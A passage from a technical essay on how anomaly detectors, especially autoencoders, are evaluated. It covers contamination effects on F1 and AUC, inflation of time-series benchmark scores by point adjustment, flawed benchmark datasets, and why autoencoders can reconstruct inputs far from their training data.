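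Papers also differ in which class they count as "positive". If we count normal inputs as positive in the example with 20 anomalies, the detector has 950 true positives, 4 false positives (the anomalies it passed) and 50 false negatives. Its F1 is 0.97 instead of 0.37. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviewed twelve popular methods and found that researchers had compared them using inconsistent choices of positive class, data split and settings.

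Recycling is still the usual practice with clean training. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) trains on 70% of the normal records and tests on the rest together with every anomaly. If a dataset has 1,000 records, 50 of them anomalies, the test set has 285 normal records and 50 anomalies, so the contamination rate rises from 5% to 15%. This makes F1 and average precision higher than they would be on the original mixture, but it doesn't make comparisons within the paper unfair, since every detector is tested on the same set.

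Researchers also still report the best F1 over all thresholds. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) has a column headed "F1 (best)", in which an autoencoder scores 0.350 on bank marketing records and 0.933 on denial-of-service attacks. (Work on time series often adds point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags one point in it.)

Cleaning the data can also change the contamination rate. The donors dataset, from a widely used benchmark collection, has 619,326 records, 5.9% of them anomalies. Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023) removed duplicate records in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, which left 35,421 records, 21.7% of them anomalies. This raises the F1 of flagging everything from 0.11 to 0.36. In a web-traffic dataset, the same step reduced the number of anomalies from 2,211 to 72. A detector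 that recognises one frequently repeated attack can therefore have very high recall on the full data and much lower recall once duplicates are removed.

### Is AUC the answer?

Fourure and colleagues recommend recycling the anomalies but reporting only the AUC. Let S⁺ be the score of a random anomaly and S⁻ the score of a random normal input. Then

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUC doesn't depend on the contamination rate, because each comparison is between one anomaly and one normal input. It also needs no threshold, and swapping the positive class doesn't change it if we also reverse the sign of the scores. Recycling anomalies into the test set therefore only helps, because having more of them makes the estimate steadier. On the arrhythmia data, recycling reduced the standard deviation of the AUC from 0.065 to 0.020.

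This makes AUC a much better way to compare detectors across papers. It does not make it a good guide to whether a detector is worth installing. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs. These are its results on 100,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 normal inputs | 999 | 98,901 |

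Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If the detector gives just two scores, one for inputs it flags and one for those it passes, its AUC is 0.945. On a test set with equal numbers of anomalies and normal inputs, the AUC is the same but 99% of the alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real at one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

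F1 and average precision depend on contamination, the share of anomalies in the test set. This makes them unreliable for comparing papers but useful here, because an operator gets more false alarms for each true alarm when anomalies are rarer. F1 on a test set with a realistic share of anomalies reflects this, and AUC does not. In the example, F1 is 0.15 at one anomaly per 1,000 inputs.

AUC can also be respectable when the top of the ranking, where an operator would look first, contains few anomalies. Under the unbiased protocol, the detector flagged about a fifth of the KDD Cup test set and had an F1 of 0.102, whereas flagging a random fifth would have given about 0.20. The highest-scoring inputs therefore included fewer anomalies than a random sample would have, yet the AUC was a respectable 0.736. AUC averages over the whole ranking, so good ordering further down offset the poor ordering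 at the top.

AUC's independence from contamination also applies only to the test set, because more anomalies in the training data change the detector itself. *ADBench* (Han, Hu et al., 2022) repeated each anomaly up to six times in both the training and the test data. With six copies, the median AUC of the unsupervised detectors fell by 16%.

A paper would do well to report the AUC together with the recall and false-alarm rate at a threshold chosen without test labels. A reader who knows roughly how rare anomalies are in their own system can then calculate the precision to expect there:

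precision = ar / (ar + (1 − a)f)

### How do autoencoders compare with simpler detectors?

The largest comparisons use tabular data, in which each input is a row of features with no order in time or space. They mostly rank detectors by AUC or average precision rather than F1. The simpler detectors are competitive. Besides principal component analysis and isolation forests, they include the k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN), which scores an input by its distance to the closest training records, and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of records around an input with the density around its neighbours.

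Han and colleagues tested 14 unsupervised methods on 57 datasets and found none statistically better than the others. They were surprised that two neural methods, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than non-neural ones, and attributed this to the difficulty of choosing a neural network's many settings without labels. Neither method is a plain autoencoder, so we can't infer how one would have ranked, but the same difficulty would apply to it. Given labels for just 1% of the anomalies, most semi-supervised methods, which combine a few labels with unlabelled records, beat the best unsupervised detector. Most fully supervised methods needed labels for 10% to do so.

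In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data*, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2024) ranked 33 algorithms, including a plain autoencoder, on 52 datasets. To avoid tuning on labels, they averaged each algorithm's AUC over a range of reasonable settings. The autoencoder's versions had one to three layers, each 20%, 30% or 50% as wide as the one before it. They trained every algorithm on the whole of each dataset, anomalies included, so the comparison tested contaminated training.

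The autoencoder came 14th, with a mean AUC of 0.719. An extended isolation forest, whose random cuts can run at an angle to the feature axes, came first with 0.770. kNN scored 0.741 and principal component analysis 0.700. No algorithm beat the autoencoder by a statistically significant margin over all the datasets, but these averages combine two types of data on which the results differed greatly.

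Bouman and colleagues divided nearly all the datasets into "global" and "local" groups by which algorithms did well on them. Global anomalies lie in sparse regions far from most of the data. Local anomalies lie in regions that are sparse only compared with the normal data nearby, such as just outside a dense cluster. The autoencoder came eighth on the global datasets. On the 17 local ones, it came 23rd with an AUC of 0.565, not much better than guessing, while kNN reached 0.737.

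One likely reason is that the detector judges reconstruction errors by the same standard across the whole dataset. An anomaly just outside a dense cluster of easily reconstructed records can have an error that is large for that neighbourhood but ordinary for the dataset. The ARES method is meant to correct for this by subtracting the errors of neighbouring inputs. Principal component analysis, which also measures each input against a single model of the whole dataset, scored even lower on the local datasets, at 0.513.

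Bouman and colleagues suggest that most of the neural networks did badly because they were designed for images rather than tables, because it is hard to find settings that suit many datasets, and because many of the datasets are probably too small. They think autoencoders did better than the other networks because their architecture and training objective are simpler.

More recent results also vary widely between datasets. In *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, the autoencoder had the best AUC on the bank marketing data, 0.731 against 0.617 for an isolation forest. In *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026), it scored 0.60 on the Amazon data, ahead of kNN and principal component analysis, but only 0.57 on heart recordings, where principal component analysis scored 0.97. A linear autoencoder can learn the same subspace as principal component analysis,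 so a gap that large may come from the training or settings rather than from a limit of autoencoders.

Newer methods are sometimes only slightly better than older ones. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.777 for its own method on 47 of ADBench's datasets, compared with 0.762 for an isolation forest and 0.741 for principal component analysis. Anyone considering an autoencoder for tabular data should therefore run an isolation forest and kNN on the same records first.

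*Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* points out that ADBench's official code duplicates the records of twelve small datasets before splitting them, so most test records in those datasets have a copy in the training set. With clean training, a detector that had only memorised its training data would therefore seem good at recognising new normal records. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that ADBench contains mainly global outliers that resemble random noise. If they are right, ADBench may overstate how well autoencoders detect anomalies, since they did much better on Bouman and colleagues' global datasets than on the local ones.

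Ding and colleagues built a successor with 2,446 datasets. They tested 14 methods: the two best from each of several earlier comparisons, plus some recent additions. They did not test a plain autoencoder. The neural detectors that learn from each dataset did worse than many classical methods, mostly because their results depended heavily on their settings. OutFormer, a pretrained network that needs no further training or tuning on a new dataset, had the best average rank. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, a classical method, came a close second but was much slower.

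The older detectors also changed places. LOF ranked 26th of 33 in Bouman and colleagues' study but joint fifth of 14 in Ding and colleagues', while the isolation forest dropped from third to 12th. The studies used different datasets and metrics, with Ding and colleagues ranking by average precision, but their decision to train only on normal records may also have contributed. In contaminated data, anomalies that lie close together make their own neighbourhood look dense, so LOF misses them.

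In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the method most similar to an autoencoder was TabPFN-OD, which placed third by average rank. It uses a pretrained network to predict each feature in turn and averages the prediction errors into an anomaly score. A large error can thus be a good sign of an anomaly in tabular data, at least when the network has to predict a value rather than copy it.

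## Why do time-series benchmarks report such high F1 scores?

Papers on time series, such as sensor logs from a water plant or a server, often report F1 scores above 0.9. Contamination is part of the reason, as it is for tabular data, but a scoring rule called point adjustment matters more. It inflates scores so much that a detector producing random numbers can reach an F1 of 0.96.

### Credit for a whole incident

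A time-series detector scores every time step, and anomalies usually last for many steps. A pump that stalls for five minutes, for example, produces 300 anomalous readings at one per second. Point adjustment counts every point in such a stretch as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The scorer then computes precision, recall and F1 over all points, leaving false alarms outside the stretch unchanged.

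Xu and colleagues introduced the adjustment rule in 2018, in a paper on monitoring web applications with a variational autoencoder. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains the idea behind it, that one alert during an incident may be enough for a timely reaction. This is sensible, since an operator who gets an alarm at the start of a five-minute fault doesn't need another every second until it ends. Yet a detector that raises only the first alarm gets almost no credit under plain F1. In an example from the 2022 paper, adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

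The trouble is that the rule also rewards a detector that knows nothing. Suppose a recording has 10,000 points, including three anomalous stretches of 300 points each, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. On average it flags 9 of the 900 anomalous points and 91 of the 9,100 normal ones. The chance that it hits a given stretch at least once is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so after adjustment it gets credit for about 95% of the anomalous points:

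| Expected counts | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous points found | 9 | 856 |
| Anomalous points missed | 891 | 44 |
| False alarms | 91 | 91 |
| Precision | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

An operator would still get 100 alarms, 91 of them false. The adjusted precision of 0.90 does not reflect this because the rule counts a lucky hit as 300 true positives but a false alarm as only one false positive.

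The inflation depends on how long each anomalous stretch is. If the same 900 anomalous points came in 90 stretches of 10, the detector would have only about a 10% chance of hitting each stretch, and its adjusted F1 would be 0.16. *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored random predictions on four blood-pressure recordings with one artificial anomaly each. The adjusted F1 was 0.94 and 0.89 on the two recordings whose anomalies lasted 111 and 102 points, but 0.15 and 0.49 on the two whose anomalies lasted 12 and 10.

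### Random numbers against trained detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, found that anomalous stretches in the popular benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 points. They showed mathematically that, with the right threshold, a random detector can get an adjusted F1 close to 1 on stretches this long. On WADI, a dataset from a scaled-down water distribution system, none of the five published methods they tested had a higher adjusted F1 than random scores, including the four that contain an autoencoder. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that, in the same experiments, the random scores had the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmarks and the lowest plain F1.

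Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, had already run such a test on seven datasets. Their random detector gives every time step a random number between 0 and 1. They compared it with the best detector in their study, which trains a separate autoencoder for each sensor. For each metric, they used the threshold that gave the highest score on the test data:

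| Dataset | Random, plain F1 | Autoencoder, plain F1 | Random, adjusted F1 | Autoencoder, adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.109 | 0.354 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.917 | 0.869 |
| SKAB (water circulation) | 0.537 | 0.538 | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.082 | 0.435 | 0.759 | 0.972 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.212 | 0.451 | 0.851 | 0.920 |
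| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.206 | 0.390 | 0.742 | 0.896 |
| DMDS (sugar production) | 0.029 | 0.531 | 0.637 | 0.723 |

The random detector beats the autoencoder on all three water datasets when the scores are adjusted. Without adjustment, the autoencoder scores much higher than the random detector on every dataset except SKAB. Anomalies make up 36.7% of the SKAB test data, so flagging every point would give an unadjusted F1 of 0.537, and the autoencoder does no better.

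The random detector scored 0.961 on WADI by flagging only 0.17% of the points, or about 290 of 172,801. Luck probably contributed, because the average anomalous stretch in WADI is about 710 points long, and a detector that flags 0.17% of points at random should miss roughly three in ten stretches of that length. Garg and colleagues used the test labels to search for the best threshold, which favors thresholds at which the random flags happen to hit more stretches than expected.

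A high adjusted F1 is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, and a poor guide to which of two detectors is better. Kim and colleagues measured the correlation between adjusted and plain F1 across the published scores of several methods and their own simple baselines. It was 0.41 on WADI and −0.59 on SWaT. These figures are rough because they cover so few methods, but a reliable metric should have produced higher correlations.

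Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) lists adjusted F1 as one of three widely adopted metrics, though it acknowledges the overestimation and also reports plain F1. Sarfraz and colleagues complain that many papers apply the adjustment without clearly saying so, and that some put adjusted scores next to other methods' unadjusted scores in the same table.

### Flaws in the datasets

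Even a perfect metric would be of limited use on many of these datasets. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined four popular collections, from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and the group that made SMD, and found four flaws.

Many of the benchmark problems are trivial, which Wu and Keogh define as solvable with one line of basic code, such as a line that flags any point differing from the previous one by more than a fixed amount. They solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%) this way. They used the labels to search for the best constants for each series separately, so the 86% is not a fair detection score, but it shows how little a detector has to learn. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly differs from the normal values by orders of magnitude.

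The anomalies are also too dense. In some NASA series, a single anomalous stretch fills more than half of the test data. A detector that flags everything therefore gets a higher F1 score. Point adjustment also inflates scores more, because a random detector is almost certain to flag at least one point in a stretch that long.

Some benchmark labels look wrong. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, such as Independence Day and a large protest. A detector that found only those unlabelled events would get an F1 of zero.

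Many anomalies come near the end of a recording, because machines often run until they fail. On the Yahoo and NASA data, a detector that always flagged the last point would score well without using the readings.

Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon all four collections. Their replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with exactly one anomaly each. A detector only has to locate the anomaly, and its score is the share of series in which it does so correctly. In some series, the evidence for the anomaly comes from a second recording. For example, they labelled a subtle irregularity in a pulse signal as an anomaly because an electrocardiogram taken at the same time showed an abnormal heartbeat.

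Even the choice of sensors can change the result. WADI has 127 sensors, but some papers use a subset without explaining the choice. When Sarfraz and colleagues tested principal component analysis, its plain F1 was 0.501 on the full set and 0.655 on a subset of 112 sensors.

### What could replace point adjustment?

Going back to plain F1 would remove the inflation, but Kim and colleagues warn that it can be too harsh. In SWaT, some points labelled as anomalous look more like normal operation than an attack, and it seems wrong to penalise a detector for not flagging them. Plain F1 also departs from the original idea that one alert may be enough.

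Garg and colleagues also treat an anomalous stretch as detected if at least one of its points is flagged, but they count each stretch once, regardless of length. Their *composite F1* is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged points that are anomalous and the share of anomalous stretches that are detected. In the example with three stretches of 300 points, these shares are 0.09 and 0.95 for the random detector, so its composite F1 is 0.16, about what it would get by flagging every point.

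Kim and colleagues proposed *PA%K*, which applies point adjustment to an anomalous stretch only if the detector has flagged more than K% of its points. K = 0 gives ordinary point adjustment and K = 100 gives plain F1. At K = 20, a stretch of 300 points needs more than 60 flagged, and a detector that flags 1% of points at random will flag about three. A random detector that flags a quarter of all points will still usually exceed 20% in every stretch, and its F1 in the example is then about 0.43, against 0.17 for flagging everything. To avoid choosing K, Kim and colleagues suggest computing F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and reporting the area under the resulting curve.

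PA%K can also underrate a detector that gives one prompt, short alarm. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) makes this objection and proposes giving credit for the whole anomalous stretch, multiplied by a factor that shrinks the later the first alarm comes.

*Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Huet, Navarro and Rossi, 2022) introduces *affiliation F1*, which gives credit to alarms that are close in time to an anomaly, including those just before the labelled stretch.

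*Volume under the surface* (VUS) needs no threshold. It builds on the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve, but adds a margin to both sides of each labelled stretch. Each margin width gives a new curve, and together the curves form a surface. The volume under this surface is called VUS-ROC or VUS-PR, depending on the type of curve.

Do these metrics resist random detectors? The most direct test so far is a single-author preprint from July 2026, Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. For each series in the UCR archive, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores that contain no information about the anomaly, such as pure noise, random walks and single spikes. A metric counts as inflated on a series if the best of N such attempts reaches 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. These are the shares of series on which that happened:

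| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Ordinary AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

With one attempt, all the replacement metrics are reasonably reliable. When only the best of several attempts counts, affiliation F1 and the ROC-based metrics become unreliable, while VUS-PR and PA%K change much less.

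Lyu explains that a random walk can score well on the ROC metrics because each series has only one anomaly. The walk drifts slowly, so it may be high throughout the anomalous stretch and get an AUC of 0.9, or be low there and get 0.1. The average is about 0.5, but single results vary widely, so the best of many attempts can score high. High precision is harder to get by luck, because the anomaly typically fills about 0.3% of the series, and a random walk that is high during the anomaly is usually high at many other times too. Affiliation F1 is lenient even without picking the best of many attempts. A single random attempt typically scores 0.68, and an alarm can be off by four times the length of the anomaly and still score almost as well as the best real detector.

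The figures for repeated attempts overstate the gain from ordinary cherry-picking, because Lyu picks the best attempt separately for each series. Someone who runs a detector ten times on the whole archive and reports the run with the best average would gain far less, since good and bad luck largely cancel out over 250 series. On SMD, the real detectors were so good that the best of 41 random attempts rarely came close, whereas on Numenta's data even VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of the series. Lyu's six reference detectors include no neural network, and the tests do not cover SWaT or WADI.

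*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines nine properties that a good metric should have and checks 37 metrics against them by proof. For example, the score must rise when a detector finds an additional anomaly and nothing else changes, fall with each extra false alarm, and be higher when the first alarm in an anomaly comes earlier. None of the 37 metrics has all nine properties. The paper was peer-reviewed at the AISTATS conference, but its analysis excludes metrics computed directly from anomaly scores, such as VUS.

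Affiliation F1 does poorly in both studies and has none of the nine properties. The studies differ on PA%K, which does well in Lyu's tests but has only two of the properties outright and two more for some values of K. Point-adjusted F1 has three. The number of properties a metric has is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives random detectors high scores. Wagner and colleagues examined whether a metric ranks two similar sets of alarms correctly, which matters more when choosing between two working detectors. Their proofs assume that the labels are correct, and Wu and Keogh give good reasons to doubt that for the older datasets.

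Wagner and colleagues propose a metric, ALARM, which mainly counts detected anomalies and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The user sets how many false alarms one detected anomaly is worth, and the default is two. Many plants could tolerate more and some could tolerate fewer, which supports the view in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) that the right metric depends on the task. For comparing detectors in general, VUS-PR from a single run currently looks like the safest choice. It is also the main metric of TSB-AD, a benchmark by Liu and Paparrizos (2024). *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a new detector, uses TSB-AD because that benchmark corrects inconsistent labels and places anomalies more realistically. *PaAno* also drops point adjustment.

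### How do autoencoders rank under stricter scoring?

A trained autoencoder should at least beat an untrained one, but Kim and colleagues found that an untrained network's plain F1 is comparable to that of published methods. They point out that a network with small random weights outputs values close to zero whatever it receives. Its reconstruction error is therefore about the size of the input, so it flags unusually large readings. This catches many of the anomalies in the popular datasets, because most of them are sudden jumps in value. Kim and colleagues suggest using the untrained network as a baseline.

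Garg and colleagues' results are more favourable to autoencoders. They combined ten models with four ways of turning the errors of many sensors into one score, and also tested several methods that come with their own score. The autoencoder that models each sensor separately came out best. These are averages over the seven datasets, with ranks out of 13:

| Model | Composite F1 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
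| One autoencoder per sensor | 0.545 | 1.6 |
| Convolutional autoencoder, all sensors | 0.505 | 3.9 |
| Fully connected autoencoder, all sensors | 0.504 | 4.7 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) autoencoder | 0.502 | 4.7 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.473 | 5.6 |
| Size of the readings, no model | 0.407 | 9.3 |
| OmniAnomaly (variational autoencoder) | 0.326 | 9.4 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder and mixture model) | 0.050 | 12.9 |

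The winning autoencoder's lead over the raw readings is statistically significant, so training did help, but its lead over principal component analysis and the other plain autoencoders is not significant.

The score made as much difference as the network. All the models in the table except the last two used a dynamic score, which compares each sensor's error eᵢ with the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of that sensor's recent errors:

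score = Σᵢ −log[1 − Φ((eᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the term in square brackets is the probability of an error at least this large. On SWaT, the composite F1 of the per-sensor autoencoder ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on the score. OmniAnomaly and DAGMM used their own fixed scores, which may explain part of their poor results. With a dynamic score, a long anomaly starts to look normal as its own errors become part of the recent errors used for comparison. Garg and colleagues suspect that this happened on SMAP, where an anomaly lasts about 1,000 minutes on average and the score was based on the previous 2,000 minutes.

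Sarfraz and colleagues are much more sceptical about deep networks. They compared published methods with very simple ones, including the reconstruction error of principal component analysis and the size of the reading at each time step. These are some of their plain F1 scores:

| Method | SWaT | WADI, 127 sensors | WADI, 112 sensors | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
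| GDN (graph network that forecasts) | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.526 |
| USAD (two autoencoders) | 0.772 | 0.279 | 0.535 | 0.426 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.773 | 0.281 | 0.441 | 0.415 |
| DAGMM | 0.770 | 0.279 | 0.520 | 0.435 |
| Size of the reading | 0.782 | 0.281 | 0.513 | 0.404 |

Principal component analysis has the highest score in every column. On SWaT and the full WADI data, the three autoencoder-based methods score almost the same as using the size of the reading as the anomaly score. We would expect this if their errors mostly reflected how large the inputs were, as in Kim and colleagues' untrained network.

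Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the outputs of several deep networks, and the linear models detected anomalies about as well as the originals. On SWaT, GDN had an F1 of 0.810 and its linear copy had 0.808. On the smaller WADI set, the linear copy of TranAD, a transformer-based detector, had a higher F1 than the original (0.572 against 0.511). Any non-linear patterns the networks had learned made little difference to detection on these datasets.

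The size of the lead over GDN on SWaT is not very reliable, because Sarfraz and colleagues chose every threshold using the test labels and reported each method with the error normalisation that worked best for it. Changing the normalisation alone moved the F1 of principal component analysis on SWaT between 0.756 and 0.833.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sarfraz and colleagues did not test a separate autoencoder for each sensor, and Garg and colleagues could not show that their per-sensor autoencoder reliably outperformed principal component analysis. Both found that complex networks such as OmniAnomaly and DAGMM did worse than simpler models. An engineer with similar sensor data should start with principal component analysis and a per-sensor autoencoder, and work on the anomaly score before trying a more complex network.

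The success of the per-sensor autoencoder also reflects the test data. It processes each sensor separately, so it would miss a broken relation between sensors, like the one between the two thermometers. Garg and colleagues judged that their datasets mostly contain anomalies in which a sensor departs from its own history, and they found no public dataset known to contain broken relations between sensors. These benchmarks therefore hardly test the main advantage of an autoencoder that processes all the sensors together.

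## Why can an autoencoder copy things it has never seen?

The thermometer detector replaces both readings with their average, so it copies the pair (100, 100) exactly, with zero error. If the room normally stays between 0 and 2 degrees, two readings of 100 probably mean a fire. Yet the detector scores them as more normal than (1.1, 0.9), an ordinary pair with an error of 0.01.

This is an example of out-of-bounds reconstruction, the accurate copying of inputs that lie far from all the training data. With a threshold of 0.1, the thermometer detector passes every pair whose readings differ by less than about 0.63. These pairs form an endless strip along the line x₁ = x₂, and the training data cover only a short piece of it.

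### Zero error at any distance

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) build on work by Bourlard and Kamp (1988) to show that the same thing happens with any number of features. They start with principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions in which the training data vary most. Suppose the data have a mean of zero, and write an input as a row x of n numbers. The d directions are the columns of a matrix V. These columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. The code of x is xV, and the copy of x is xVVᵀ.

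Now choose any d numbers, write them as a row c, and construct the input a = cVᵀ, which is a weighted sum of the retained directions. Its copy is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so its error is zero whatever c is. The length of a equals the length of c, so we can make it as large as we like. If every training input lies within a distance R of the origin, an a of length R + 1,000 is at least 1,000 away from all of them. For any distance, there is therefore an input at least that far from all the training data that the detector copies perfectly.

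A linear autoencoder has the same weakness, because Baldi and Hornik proved that the best one projects onto the same subspace. Its encoder weights are VC and its decoder weights are C⁻¹Vᵀ, where C is some invertible matrix, so their product is VVᵀ. Adding more linear layers makes no difference, since successive linear steps amount to one. If the layers also have constant terms, the best constants only move the subspace so that it passes through the mean of the data.

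The proof assumes clean training data and a network trained to its optimum, so neither better data nor longer training would help. But it only shows that such inputs exist. A subspace fills almost none of the input space, so an anomaly with random values would almost certainly lie outside it. The worrying anomalies keep the normal relations between features while the values become extreme, as when an overloaded motor's current, temperature and vibration all rise in their usual proportions. Simple range alarms on each sensor would catch many of these, so it makes sense to keep them alongside the autoencoder.

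### Several groups of normal data

A linear network can also copy anomalies whose values are not extreme. Suppose a machine has 50 sensors and two pumps that never run at the same time in normal operation. Let p be the sensor readings when the first pump runs and q the readings when the second runs, both measured as departures from the machine at rest. When a linear network is given the sum of two inputs, it outputs the sum of their separate outputs, so a network that copies p and q exactly must also copy p + q. The sensors would show roughly p + q if both pumps ran at once, which could be the fault the operator wants to detect.

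Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, that if normal data lie on several flat surfaces and a linear autoencoder can output every point on them, it can also output every point in their combined span. They call the resulting failure "join blindness".

In one example, the normal data lie near two lines that cross, and the anomalies lie in the same plane but away from both lines. A linear autoencoder had an average error of 0.143 on new normal data and 0.136 on the anomalies, with an AUC of 0.456, slightly worse than guessing. A non-linear autoencoder with the same code size had an average error of 0.244 on the normal data and 1.624 on the anomalies, with an AUC of 1. Non-linear units can therefore solve the problem, at least in an example this simple. In practice, the result depends on what the network learns to do between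 groups of normal data, which the training loss does not control.

### What a non-linear network does beyond its data

Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network applies a single formula, Ax + b, to its input x, where A is a matrix and b a list of constants. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) explains that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with one formula in each. This also holds for networks with convolutional layers and skip connections.

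Since the number of regions is finite, someone who moves away from the data in a straight line must eventually enter a last region and stay in it. From then on, no unit switches and the network is linear. The thermometer detector shows what can follow. Give it a single ReLU unit, so that the code is

h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2)

and the copy is (h, h). The unit is on for every normal temperature above 0 and stays on however hot the room gets, so the detector still copies (100, 100) perfectly. For (−100, −100) the unit is off, the copy is (0, 0) and the error is 10,000. The detector would notice extreme cold but miss a fire.

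The linear behaviour can start almost immediately outside the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks to predict curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The R² (the share of variation that the line explains) was always above 0.99. The accompanying proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width under idealised training, but the experiments also included deeper and narrower ones. None of the networks was an autoencoder.

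Where a network is linear, it copies an input only if its output moves as far as the input and in the same direction. If the output moves only 98% as far, the error grows by 2 units for every 100 the input moves, and becomes large at a great distance. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate well when the function to be learned is itself linear and the training data extend in all directions. Copying is a linear function, which favours out-of-bounds reconstruction, but the normal data for an autoencoder often extend in only a few directions, so a particular network may or may not copy distant inputs well.

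The output of a sigmoid unit levels off and always stays between 0 and 1. If the last hidden layer consists of sigmoid units, the network's outputs also stay within fixed bounds. The network therefore cannot copy an input far outside those bounds, and the reconstruction error must grow as the input moves farther from them.

Bouman and Heskes classify activation functions by smoothness and consider those with a kink, like ReLU, the most prone to out-of-bounds reconstruction. Whether the function levels off probably matters more than whether it is smooth. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, keeps growing for large positive inputs and goes to zero for large negative ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network diverged in both directions, even though GELU itself flattens out in one. It also warns that the theorem about ReLU networks does not automatically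 apply to smooth units, so a GELU autoencoder would have to be tested separately.

A non-linear network can also copy points that lie between clusters of normal data. Suppose it uses codes near −1 for one cluster and codes near 1 for another. Because the decoder is continuous, its output follows an unbroken path between the clusters as the code moves from −1 to 1, and some points on that path resemble no normal data. If the encoder maps one of these points back to the code that produced it, the network copies the point exactly.

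For a linear autoencoder at its optimum, the error is the distance from the input to the nearest possible output. Yamaç and colleagues point out that a non-linear autoencoder may not produce the nearest output, so its error can be larger than that distance but never smaller. A low error therefore proves that the input is close to something the network can produce, which may be nothing like the training data. A high error is weaker evidence that the input is far from every possible output, because the encoder may have mapped it to a poor code.

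### Tests on two-dimensional data

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on artificial data with two features, so they could map the error over the whole plane. Each dataset consisted of either clusters of 100 points each or 100 noisy points along the curve x₂ = x₁². Most of the networks had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, and the output layer was always linear. They counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect copying.

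| Normal data | Hidden units | What the error map showed |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | Near-perfect copying well outside the data |
| Two clusters | ReLU | Good copying in an area between the clusters |
| Points along a curve | ReLU | Large areas of near-perfect copying beyond the data |
| One cluster | Sigmoid | Good copying that ended about where the data did |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | A band of low error between the clusters |

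With one cluster and ReLU units, the reconstruction error was lower far outside the data than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Any threshold low enough to catch these distant points would also flag many normal ones. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but some errors were still worryingly low.

To better model the bend in the curve data, they also tried a deeper network with layers of 2, 100, 20, 1, 20, 100 and 2 units, but it had the same problem.

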